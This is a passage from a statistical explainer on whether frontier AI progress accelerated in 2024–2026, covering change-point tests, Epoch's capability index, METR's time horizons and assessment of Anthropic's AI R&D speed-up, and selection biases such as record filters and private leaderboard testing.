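where *k* is the number of constants. Lower is better. With 17 points, every extra constant adds 2.83. Epoch's straight line has two constants and a BIC of 50.4, and the hinge, counting its date, has four and a BIC of 47.0.

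Half the difference between two BICs is approximately the logarithm of the *Bayes factor*, the number by which to multiply the odds in favour of the better model after seeing the data. Epoch calculated a Bayes factor of 5.7 in favour of a hinge over a straight line. Someone who initially thought the straight line four times as likely should now give the hinge odds of 5.7 to 4, or a probability of 59%, while someone who thought the two equally likely should give it 85%.

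The BIC counts the change-point as one ordinary parameter, but searching thousands of dates for it gives the model more freedom than one ordinary parameter would. In simulations that Casini and Perron cite, a sequence of tests found the right number of breaks more often than criteria like the BIC did.

A *Bayesian change-point model* gives a probability for each possible date of the break instead of a single best date. The analyst first assigns a probability to "no break" and divides the remainder among the possible dates. For each date, and for no break, the model calculates how probable the observed scores are, averaged over all plausible slopes. It then multiplies each result by the initial probability and rescales the products so that they add up to one, which gives the new probabilities.

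When the record is short, the initial probabilities can decide which break date is judged more likely. With the best-fitting hinge for each date, the 17 ECI scores are only about 3.3 times as probable with a break on 8 April 2024 as with one on 12 September, when o1 was released. An analyst who had good independent reasons to expect a break at that release, and gave September more than 3.3 times the initial probability of April, would still consider September more likely.

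### A jump, a bend or a gradual curve

A hinge is only one way for a trend to change. AI could also have made a one-time jump and then continued at its old pace:

*y* = *a* + *b* · *t*, plus a constant *d* from date *τ* onwards.

A jump raises every later point on the line by *d*, while a change in slope adds more every year, so the difference matters a great deal for forecasts. Progress could also have sped up gradually, with no change-point. A quadratic curve is a simple model of this, and fitting a hinge to such a curve will still give a best-fitting date somewhere in the middle. Epoch acknowledged that its analysis didn't compare the hinge with smoothly accelerating growth, although its later comparison of eight curves did.

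The table below shows all four models fitted to Epoch's 17 scores. The last column extends each fit to 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.

| Model | Constants | RSS | BIC | Predicted ECI, 9 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 237 | 50.4 | 156.9 |
| Change of slope, 8 April 2024 | 4 | 138 | 47.0 | 162.9 |
| Jump of 7.3 points, 17 December 2024 | 4 | 147 | 48.0 | 156.7 |
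| Quadratic curve | 3 | 180 | 48.6 | 163.4 |

The jump fits the data up to December 2025 almost as well as the change of slope does. They differ by one BIC point, which corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 1.6. An analyst at the time could not have ruled out that the full o1 model, released on 17 December 2024, had raised the frontier by seven points and left the pace unchanged at just under nine points a year.

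Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5. The straight line and the jump both predicted scores almost six points too low, which is about five months of progress at the recent pace. The change of slope and the quadratic were both within one point. Epoch had re-estimated the index since the predictions, but this moved most scores near the frontier by a point or less. Fable 5 could have been an unusually good model, but it was also within a point of the line Epoch drew through all the record-setting reasoning models.

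So the faster pace lasted, which is much better evidence of a real change than the borderline tests on the first 17 scores. The later result doesn't show whether the change was sudden, because the hinge and the quadratic differ by only half a point in June 2026, even though the pace is still increasing in the quadratic.

### How well the break can be dated

Epoch repeated its search on data redrawn at random from the original set, and obtained these 90% intervals:

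- 6 to 11 ECI points a year before the break;
- 13 to 18 points a year after it;
- a slope ratio of 1.3 to 3.1;
- a break between 17 March 2023 and 19 August 2024.

The date is uncertain by 17 months mainly because the early data are sparse. Of the 17 record-setting models, only six came out before April 2024, and four of those appeared between December 2021 and March 2022. Only GPT-4 set a new record in the almost two years between GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Opus. The early pace also depends on where the data start. The frontier rose by about 10 points a year from Gopher to Claude 3 Opus, but by only 4 a year from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3 Opus. Epoch AI advises caution with any ECI score from before 2023.

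A contributor to the forum LessWrong tried something similar with METR's time horizons. They removed a random 20% of the state-of-the-art models, fitted two lines to the rest, and repeated this a few thousand times. The break dates ran from 2023.0 (the start of January 2023) at the 5th percentile to 2024.36 (mid-May 2024) at the 95th. The median was 2024.31 (late April), and half of the dates fell between 2024.14 and 2024.35 (late February to early May).

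These dates are close to the April break in the ECI, but their narrow cluster may reflect the influence of one weak model more than the date on which progress sped up. The dates bunch at the late end of the range, and 2024.36 is almost exactly when OpenAI released GPT-4o, on 13 May 2024. GPT-4o's time horizon was well below the trend, and a low point followed by high ones pulls the fitted hinge toward it. Epoch's own fit to METR's horizons put the break in October, later than more than 95% of the dates in the LessWrong exercise.

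When Epoch resampled its data, the hinge had a lower BIC than the straight line about 80% of the time. This shows that the bend doesn't depend on one or two models. It doesn't give the chance that a steady trend would produce such a bend, because if noise bent the original data, most of the resampled datasets will be bent too. To estimate that chance, an analyst has to simulate records without a break, as Hansen did.

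### Two kinds of model

A frontier trend can bend even if the trend for each kind of model is straight. Suppose ordinary language models improve slowly along one straight line, and reasoning models appear later on a higher, steeper line. The best score at any time follows the first line and then switches to the second. An analyst who sees only the best scores will find a break in the trend at that date, although the break came from one kind of model replacing another.

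This reading predicted later scores best on three of the four measures in Epoch AI's April 2026 report. In September 2026, Epoch AI updated the two lines for the ECI. The reasoning frontier, with 13 models, rose by 14 points a year, and the non-reasoning frontier, with 10, rose by 6. When the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, their line was already 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line, or about nine months of progress at the slower pace.

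A break in April 2024 is roughly what the arrival of reasoning models would produce, even though they arrived five months later, in September. Epoch's hinge forces its two segments to meet, so it can't represent a jump. When a trend jumps and then becomes steeper, the best-fitting hinge usually comes before the jump, near the point where the steeper line, extended backwards, would cross the slower one. For Epoch's two lines, that point is in early February 2024.

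The case for two populations also has weaknesses, because the slope of the non-reasoning line depends heavily on GPT-4, which came out almost a year before the other nine models on it. Without GPT-4, the slope rises from 6.4 to 10.8 points a year, and reasoning models improved only about 1.3 times as fast as non-reasoning ones. From Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, the non-reasoning frontier gained 11 points, compared with 0.3 points in the year before. Either GPT-4 was far above the trend when it came out, or progress in models without explicit reasoning had sped up as well.

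A model's label also depends mostly on its release date. For simplicity, Epoch classed every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, and every model up to then as non-reasoning except for seven that it listed. The two groups overlap for less than six months. Reasoning models clearly scored higher in that period, but it is too short to compare slopes. Almost all the evidence that reasoning models improve faster therefore comes from comparing 2025 and 2026 with 2023 and 2024, and anything else that sped up progress in the later years would produce the same difference.

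### Why a break doesn't identify its cause

A change-point test can show at best that the pace changed around a certain time, and anything else that changed around then could be the cause. Reasoning models arrived together with heavier reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer, and changes in the benchmarks could also have contributed. A 17-month interval for the date of the change allows even more possible causes.

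In the LessWrong exercise, the uncertain date of the break made its cause harder to identify. The author leaned towards step-by-step reasoning, because the other candidates, training on human feedback and a technique companies had kept secret, seemed much less likely. But the date fitted imperfectly, since the break came months before o1-preview and several models without such reasoning were already on the faster line. Commenters suggested reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which companies may have used before they released any reasoning model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, was unusually good at programming for a non-reasoning model. The author later fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models and saw the result as good evidence that reasoning was the cause, but noted that companies may have expanded reinforcement learning at the same time.

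Better evidence would come from comparisons in which only one factor differs. For example, testing the same model with reasoning switched on and off would show how much reasoning adds to its score. Repeating the test on successive models would show whether that contribution grows. If it doesn't, reasoning could explain a jump in scores but not a steeper slope.

### Detecting an acceleration as it happens

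For safety planning, noticing an acceleration soon after it starts would be more useful than dating it two years later. Ho and colleagues tested whether their method of combining benchmarks could detect an acceleration early, using simulated data for which they knew the right answer.

In a typical simulation, AI capability rises steadily from 2020 and doubles its pace at the start of 2027. The simulation creates 600 models spread over ten years, scatters them randomly around the trend, and adds 30 benchmarks whose difficulty rises at a constant rate. It tests each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks and discards scores below 5% or above 95%. The statistical method uses only the remaining scores to estimate each model's capability. It then fits a hinge to the frontier models and counts an acceleration as detected if the slope ratio exceeds a threshold.

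With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months if all models sped up. Noise had the largest effect on detection time, which grew 4.1 times as long on average when noise rose from half the baseline level to four times the baseline level. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter of them did. The size of the acceleration made little difference, and a fourfold speed-up took only slightly less time to detect than a twofold one.

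But the method also raised many false alarms. When Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress, it reported an acceleration in 38% of cases on average, and in 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. This is probably because the rule uses only the ratio of the slopes and not their uncertainty. Soon after a supposed break, the second line is fitted to only a few models and can be very steep by chance. Hansen advises against searching the last 15% of a record for this reason, but a monitor that followed this advice on a four-year record could not detect a break in the past seven months.

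An alarm is therefore only moderate evidence of a real acceleration. If 20% of periods contained a real acceleration and the method always detected it, true alarms would occur in 20% of periods. False alarms would occur in 38% of the other 80%, or about 30% of all periods, so only about two in five alarms would be genuine. Ho and colleagues call their detection rule "ad hoc" and recommend using it to decide when to investigate further.

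Real monitoring would also have less data than the simulation, which adds 60 models a year. About 15 of those arrive in the three months after the break, more than METR's entire January 2026 set. Epoch's ECI dataset comes closer, with 149 models over four years, but its errors may be less regular than the simulated ones.

Ho and colleagues also ran the method on real scores from 2023 onwards. It placed a break in April 2024, with capability rising by 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after it. The slope ratio was 1.95, just below their threshold of 2, so the 2024 speed-up would not have counted as an acceleration. When they added the sparser data from before 2023, the ratio fell to about 1.7 and the break moved to mid-2024.

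## Did progress speed up again in 2025 and 2026?

By mid-2026, the faster pace that began in 2024 had lasted about two years. Evidence of a further speed-up came mostly from one company, Anthropic. In April 2026, Anthropic's own capability index began rising faster with a single new model. In November 2026, after eleven weeks at the company, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had until October 2025.

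### One high score in April

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The system card, a document of test results that accompanies a new model, introduced the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. The AECI uses Epoch's statistical method and covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, but most of its several hundred benchmarks are internal. Few models and tests link the internal results to the public ones, so AECI scores aren't directly comparable with ECI scores.

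To look for an acceleration, Anthropic fitted two straight lines to the scores of its own models that had set a new high, trying the break between the lines at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the pace rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a slope ratio of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, released only ten weeks after Opus 4.5, the pace rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a ratio of 4.28.

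A simplified calculation shows how one score can produce both ratios. Anthropic later put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above an old trend of 13.6 points a year. Suppose that every earlier model lies exactly on that trend. If the break is at Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview is the only model after it, so the second line must pass exactly through its score. The line has 61 days, or 0.167 years, to climb the extra 5.8 points:

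new slope = 13.6 + 5.8 / 0.167 ≈ 48 points a year, or 3.6 times the old pace.

If the break is at Opus 4.5, the second line starts 0.367 years before Mythos Preview and also has to stay close to Opus 4.6, which came 0.2 years after the break and is on the old trend. Least squares then gives

new slope = 13.6 + (0.367 × 5.8) / (0.2² + 0.367²) ≈ 26 points a year, or 1.9 times the old pace.

The ratio depends almost as much on the announcement date as on where the break is placed. If Anthropic had announced the same model with the same score 30 days later, the ratio for a break at Opus 4.6 would have been 2.4 instead of 3.6.

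The score was also uncertain. Most of the benchmarks in the AECI are too easy for Mythos Preview, so only a few help determine how far it is above the other models. Anthropic said that its greatest uncertainty was the choice of benchmarks, and that the size of the bend varied significantly with the data and method. It concluded that its trend had bent upwards, but didn't know whether later models would continue the new trend.

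### Claude Opus 4.7 lands near the old line

Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview. For the Opus 4.7 system card, Anthropic fitted a line to the eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6 and found that Opus 4.7 was only about 1 point above it, well within the error. Mythos Preview's 5.8 points equal about five months of progress at the old pace.

Opus 4.7 didn't affect the slope ratio because it scored lower than Mythos Preview and so didn't set a record. Including it in the simplified calculation would cut the ratio for a break at Opus 4.6 from 3.6 to 2.3.

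Size may explain the difference between the two models. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd pointed out that Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times as large. An unusually big increase in training compute would bring future progress forward once, and Anthropic could not repeat it every few months. Todd also thought the score might be a fluke, or that Anthropic might be catching up after lagging on the public index.

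Outside analysts who converted the AECI score to Epoch's scale got about 161, roughly on the industry's trend. This is weaker evidence than a separate measurement, because the conversion starts from Anthropic's own scores. Todd proposed waiting to see whether the next one or two major models were also above the trend.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Many of those later models were not public. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

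METR controlled its methods and conclusions. It took no payment, although Anthropic provided free use of its models. But Anthropic could decline requests for data and redact anything that wasn't already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers.

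The main estimate METR could publish is that the AECI slope since October 2025 is 1.9 times the slope from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement, which also draws on the redacted evidence, is that the ratio is about 2, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

When METR varied the analysis, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. A ratio of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration, yet the confidence interval excludes anything below 1.5. It is therefore less certain that progress sped up at all than the interval alone implies.

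The ratio falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case part of the later rise only corrects for that and 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the competitors' scores overstate their models' abilities and the ratio for Anthropic's models alone is the better guide.

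Whether the speedup is slightly below or slightly above 2 matters in practice. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which requires progress to be twice as fast as the company's best sustained pace before AI contributed much, plausibly because AI is automating research. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher value plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A slope ratio with an interval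 from 1.5 to 2.8 can't establish whether the company is above or below 2.

### What the unreleased models changed

Anthropic earlier estimated a slope ratio of about 1.7 in the system card for a Haiku model. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent internal models raised the estimate to about 1.9. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) This increase is small compared with the estimate's uncertainty, but the extra models help distinguish a jump from a change of slope.

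If there was only a jump at Mythos Preview and the old pace then continued, a model released six months later should score about 7 or 8 points more than Mythos Preview, compared with about 14 more at the new pace of roughly 29 points a year. Mowshowitz thinks the public models alone could support only a jump, but the internal models rule this out because their scores keep rising further above the old trend.

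A jump combined with a smaller change of slope remains possible. The LessWrong contributor dprkay had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's graph in several ways (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026). With a jump at Mythos, a slope 1.63 times the old one fitted the later scores well. When the steeper slope started ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, to give researchers time to benefit from it, the ratio was 1.69. dprkay guesses that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached twice the old pace only recently.

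The unreleased models also add less information than the same number of independent models would. Two of them have the same dates as public models and differ from them by only 1.6 or 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the new pace. The contributor takes each pair to be two versions of the same underlying model. If so, any luck in the original training affected both versions.

An unreleased model is also hard to date because it has no release date. METR could use the day most Anthropic employees got access to the model. This works well if METR uses internal dates for released models too. Using internal dates for the newest models and public dates for older ones would shorten the time between them and make the latest progress look faster.

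### The public index in November 2026

There was little public evidence of a second acceleration until the autumn. In September, Epoch AI still said the best ECI score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. Epoch's newsletter of 11 November gave it a record score of 174, five points above the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. About a week later, Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it.

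GPT-5 scored 150 points in August 2025, close to the trend. At 14 points a year, the frontier would reach just under 168 fifteen months later. Fable 5.2 is more than 6 points above that, or five to six months ahead. Between these two models alone, the pace was about 19 points a year, which is 1.4 times the earlier rate and happens to match METR's estimate for all developers.

This calculation has the same weakness as Anthropic's in April, since it relies on a high score at the end of the series. Part of the gap could also come from changes to the index. Epoch first scored GPT-6 Astra at 166, but by November its score was 169. However, the tie with GPT-6.2 Astra makes a fluke less likely, because two companies reached the same level within weeks of each other.

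The public frontier can also hide an acceleration at one company. The frontier is only the best score from any developer, so a company that starts behind can double its pace without affecting it until that company catches up with the leader. A steady ECI trend through the summer is therefore compatible with a much faster pace at Anthropic.

### From faster scores to faster progress

The evidence that Anthropic's scores are rising faster is fairly good, though the ratio is uncertain. Whether AI itself is improving faster depends on what the benchmarks measure. METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks, and the AECI consists mostly of tests that Anthropic chose to track. Todd's best guess was that Anthropic's tests include more programming and long tasks than Epoch's benchmarks do, while high scores on Epoch's index depend more on mathematics. If so, Anthropic's models could be improving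 faster at programming without a similar change elsewhere.

METR's time horizons provide a partial check. Their doubling time in November was about 3.6 months (110 days), only slightly shorter than the 131 days METR estimated in January. If the rate of progress on METR's software tasks had doubled across the industry, the doubling time should have fallen to about 65 days. But this trend covers the best public models from every developer over several years, so a recent change at one company would only partly affect it.

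Results from real work are less encouraging. Naam used ECI scores to predict the length of task that recent models could complete 80% of the time, and compared the predictions with internal data from OpenAI and Google. The predicted lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. This gap mainly concerns the level of ability, and AI could do far worse on real work than on benchmarks yet improve just as quickly at both. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Four months of data from another company can't refute METR's estimate for Anthropic, but they are a reason not to apply it to all research work.

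METR's case doesn't depend on the AECI alone. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the redacted material included a wide range of other evidence for an acceleration. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. METR cautions that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its staff and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it.

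### Is AI the cause?

In April, Anthropic was confident that AI had not caused the bend at Mythos Preview. It interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify, and they had received little help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic also checked several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution. The contributions were real but smaller than they first seemed, and some were reliable work on an approach a person had specified.

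Anthropic also pointed out that the bend could reflect help only from models before Mythos Preview, which had not yet helped to build a successor. Its findings are therefore compatible with METR's view in November that most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, is due to AI. METR calls this judgement substantially uncertain and thinks that other factors played a larger role in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation. This weakens Todd's suggestion that an unusually large training run explains the lasting change in pace, though a large run could still have contributed to a jump at Mythos.

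If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.18 times the old pace. AI would therefore multiply the pace by 1.9 / 1.18, or about 1.6.

Researchers would have to become much more productive than that, because progress also depends on compute. Cotra's calculation treats capability as the product of training compute and better methods, so their growth rates add up. If the two grow equally fast and compute growth stays the same, methods must improve three times as fast to double the overall growth rate. Developing methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If these matter equally, progress in methods is proportional to the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times as much labour. Cotra starts by assuming that methods improve two to three times as fast, which implies a labour speed-up of 4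 to 9 times. Cotra then raises the estimate to about 10 times because ideas get harder to find as the easier ones run out. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from internal models.

Such self-reports have proved unreliable. METR once found that software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. When Anthropic's staff reported an average speed-up of 4 from Mythos Preview, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated the true figure at about 1.6, according to Todd. If staff still overestimate by the same factor, the speed-up of 12 they now report would really be about 5, near the low end of Cotra's initial range.

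Anthropic's code output provides another estimate. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Assuming that each line was as good and as concise as before, Kwa (2026) concluded that AI coding tools had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

In April, Anthropic thought that labour mattered less than it does in Cotra's model. It estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a speed-up of about 40, roughly ten times the 4 that its staff reported. If progress rises as a fixed power of labour, that power is ln 2 / ln 40, or 0.19, and a speed-up of 12 would multiply progress by 1.6. This equals the contribution implied by METR's 80%. The match is partly luck, since METR's estimate is a guess and the 12 is an informal self-report, but it shows that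 a large AI contribution is possible even if labour has a weak effect on progress.

The main alternative explanation is that Anthropic's speed-up is a late version of the one in 2024. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist separated the public ECI by developer and found that the 2024 acceleration was almost entirely OpenAI's. Anthropic's pace didn't change at the time. It roughly doubled in late 2025, and the company then caught up with OpenAI. Each company therefore sped up once, rather than the whole industry doubling its pace twice. On this reading, Anthropic gained from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning about a year after OpenAI did. Nobody credited AI coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration in 2024, when those agents were still weak.

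This explanation also accounts for the lower ratio of 1.4 for all developers, because the industry's baseline already included OpenAI's faster pace. It fits METR's view that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025. But it doesn't explain why OpenAI's own pace would rise again. From GPT-5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI gained about 24 points in 15 months, or 19 points a year, compared with 14 for the earlier trend. Two models are weak evidence, but if later OpenAI models stay above the earlier trend, Anthropic's late start can't fully explain the speedup.

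Hiring could also have contributed. Two of the 11 Anthropic researchers quoted in METR's assessment mentioned it, according to the contributor who redrew the graph, and one of them considered it the biggest factor. Another researcher favoured an explanation that Anthropic redacted, disclosing only that it was unrelated to AI.

METR's reasons for the 80% estimate are also redacted, so outsiders can't weigh them against these alternatives. Later scores will provide a better test. A one-time gain from reinforcement learning should leave Anthropic on a steeper but straight trend. If AI keeps getting better at research, the trend should keep getting steeper, unless new ideas become harder to find just as quickly. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

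## Which models and results enter the record?

We can use later scores to test the explanations for Anthropic's speed-up only if those scores enter the public record. For that to happen, a company has to release the model, a tester has to measure it, and an analyst has to decide to include the result on the chart. The benchmark's designers have already chosen its questions. Each of these choices can distort a trend even when every number on the chart is correct.

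### Twenty equally good models

Epoch and METR usually apply the *state-of-the-art-on-release filter*, which keeps a model only if it scored higher than every model released before it. This removes small, cheap models that weren't built to be the best, but a model can pass the filter by scoring well by chance.

Suppose that companies release 20 models of exactly the same ability, one after another, and that each score contains some random error. The first model is a record automatically, and the second has a 1 in 2 chance of beating it. In general, model number *k* sets a record if its score is the highest of the first *k*. Each of those *k* models is equally likely to have the highest score, so the probability is 1/*k*, and the expected number of records is

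1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/20 ≈ 3.6.

An analyst who plots only the records will typically see a few points, each higher than the last, even though AI made no progress. The chance of seeing no trend is only 1 in 20, because that happens only if the first model has the highest score.

The false rise grows with the size of the errors. If the errors follow a bell curve, the best of 20 scores is on average 1.87 standard deviations too high. The table below shows the effect on models with a true time horizon of 60 minutes, assuming a standard deviation of 0.51 doublings, which is roughly the figure for METR's horizons.

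| Equal models released | Expected records | Average error of the best score, in standard deviations | Apparent best horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 60 minutes |
| 5 | 2.3 | 1.16 | 90 minutes |
| 10 | 2.9 | 1.54 | 103 minutes |
| 20 | 3.6 | 1.87 | 116 minutes |
| 40 | 4.3 | 2.16 | 129 minutes |

These figures are upper estimates for METR, because the models it tests attempt the same tasks, and an error that all models share can't change their ranking.

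Some of METR's real records beat the previous one by so little that luck could explain the gain. On its original tasks, the record time horizon rose from 94 minutes (o3, April 2025) to 109 (xAI's Grok 4, July), 114 (Claude Opus 4.1, August) and 138 (GPT-5, also August). Grok 4 and Opus 4.1 together raised the record by 0.28 of a doubling, about half the typical error of a single horizon estimate.

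Luck in record-setting results has little effect on a long trend. If ability rises steadily and companies release models at a constant rate, record-setters soon have about the same luck on average, which raises the trend line without changing its slope. The exception is the start of the series, because the first model enters the record without having to beat another. In METR's January figures, the horizon rose by 6.5 doublings from the first GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5. If luck added 0.51 doublings to Opus 4.5's result and none to GPT-4's, that rise is about 9% too large. Over a single year at the January pace, the same luck would make the rise 22% too large.

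### When companies release more models

Luck makes the record rise faster when companies start to release models more often. Suppose all models are equally good, so their scores differ only by luck, and five come out in the first year. If another five come out in the second year, the expected record rises by 0.38 standard deviations during that year. If 20 come out instead, it rises by 0.80, about twice as much, only because there are more chances for a lucky score.

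Models also differ in real ability, so if a company releases four times as many, its best one will probably be better. That is a real improvement in what AI can do at a given date, but it is weaker evidence of how fast the underlying methods are improving.

The release rate also affects a record of the best available score for each day. Suppose ability rises steadily by 12 points a year and each new model comes out as soon as it is ready. With yearly releases, the best public score stays flat between releases and is on average 6 points below current ability. With monthly releases, it is on average only half a point below. If companies switch from yearly to monthly releases, the average best score rises by 17.5 points from one year to the next instead of 12, even though research is no faster.

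In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI noted that a higher rate of releases "mechanically looks like faster progress". This was one reason why its comparison of eight curves used four versions of each dataset. Each version has its own weakness:

| Preparation | What the analyst fits | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| State of the art on release | Every model that beat all earlier ones | Favours lucky scores |
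| Named releases | The main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whatever their scores | Companies choose the names, and these three companies are known to have done well |
| Daily maximum | The best score so far, repeated for each day | Rises faster when releases become more frequent |
| Daily interpolation | A straight line between successive records, with one value for each day | Uses the next record before it exists |

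For the two versions with one point per model, Epoch also averaged forecast errors both over models and over days. Averaging over days kept months with many models from counting more than months with few.

Epoch's conclusions held in all four versions of the data, but the versions are not independent checks, because both daily versions start from the same record-setting models as the first. Only the version based on named releases avoids the filter that keeps just the record-setting models, so it is the most important check for lucky records. Because the conclusions held there too, the filter probably didn't create the acceleration. No way of preparing the data can correct for missing scores.

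### Models without a measurement

METR has limited capacity and needs at least one to two weeks to test a model. It prioritizes evaluations that help assess the risks of AI acting autonomously, and sometimes tests a model to answer a research question or out of curiosity. A missing model affects a frontier trend only if it would have set a record. Claude Opus 4.7, one of the three models still missing from METR's page in May 2026, probably would not have set one, since it scored below Mythos Preview on Anthropic's own index.

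Gaps among the most capable models do more damage, because leaving out models that are too good for the test will make the trend look slower than it was or end early. METR publishes a time horizon once a model is public and METR has an estimate it "can stand behind", which is hard to get for a model that solves most of the longest tasks. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously tested could solve, and METR could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR gave no time horizon but described the results as consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance, relying partly on information from Anthropic.

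Verbal judgements can fill part of the gap, but an analyst can't fit a trend line to them. In November, METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". METR based this mainly on one task, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on information from Anthropic, which could review and edit METR's text before publication.

Models can also leave the record when a tester changes its tasks. For the January revision, METR re-estimated horizons for only 14 of the 33 models measured on the old suite, and the number of state-of-the-art models fell from 17 to 11. METR skipped models that were no longer available, needed major changes to the software connecting them to their tools, or were far from the frontier at release. The January table has no new horizon for Grok 4, Opus 4.1 or GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which all set METR records in 2025.

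The withdrawal of old models is a particular problem because early points strongly affect the slope. METR tested the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on the new tasks before it was withdrawn, but only with its older testing software, Vivaria. At least two other models, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher with Vivaria than with its replacement. GPT-4o's horizon on the new tasks was 6 minutes with Vivaria and 5 with the replacement. If the March 2023 GPT-4 had the same advantage, correcting for it would shorten the doubling time in the earlier seven-model fit only slightly, from 131 days to about 128.

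### What companies choose to publish

Companies keep some models private, as Anthropic did with several in 2026, and choose when to release the others. They may also choose which scores the public sees. The best-documented case is Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The site converts these votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each model's skill from which models it beat and which it lost to.

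*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers. It found that Chatbot Arena let a few developers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested 10 in the first three months of 2025. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, an AI company with models on the same leaderboard.

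Picking the best of *N* results creates the same bias as the filter on records. If *β̂*₁ to *β̂*_*N* are the measured skills of *N* versions, then

E[max(*β̂*₁, …, *β̂*_*N*)] > E[*β̂*_*k*]

whenever *N* is at least 2 and the measurements contain any error, even if the versions are identical. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted the same Cohere model twice. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

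The reported error margins were about 20 points in each direction. If these are 95% margins, the standard deviation is about 10.5 points, and chance alone raises the highest score by an average of 6 points with two identical versions and 21 points with 27. The gain can be larger when the versions differ in quality. Two variants of a bigger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models ranked between them. The size of the larger gain is unclear because the paper reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. More versions should raise the maximum, so both figures can't be right for the same simulation.

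If every company had always published the best score from 27 versions, all scores would be too high by a similar amount and the slope of the trend would be unchanged. The practice creates false progress while it spreads. Going from one version to 27 adds 21 points through luck, but doubling the number to 54 adds only about 3 more.

Developers can also train for the leaderboard. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's final training from zero to 70%, its win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, an automatic test that closely tracks the leaderboard. The training did little to improve its performance on other tasks. Unlike a lucky score, this gain would appear again in a second test on the same leaderboard, and an analyst could easily mistake it for general progress.

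METR's horizons are less exposed to selective reporting because METR runs the tests and doesn't let companies withdraw results for public models. But companies still choose which version to release and can restrict what METR says about work done inside the company. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's October assessment, so readers can't tell whether the public evidence is typical.

### Tests made from failures

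Benchmark authors often pick questions that current models get wrong. This keeps a new test from being saturated at release, but it makes the first scores artificially low.

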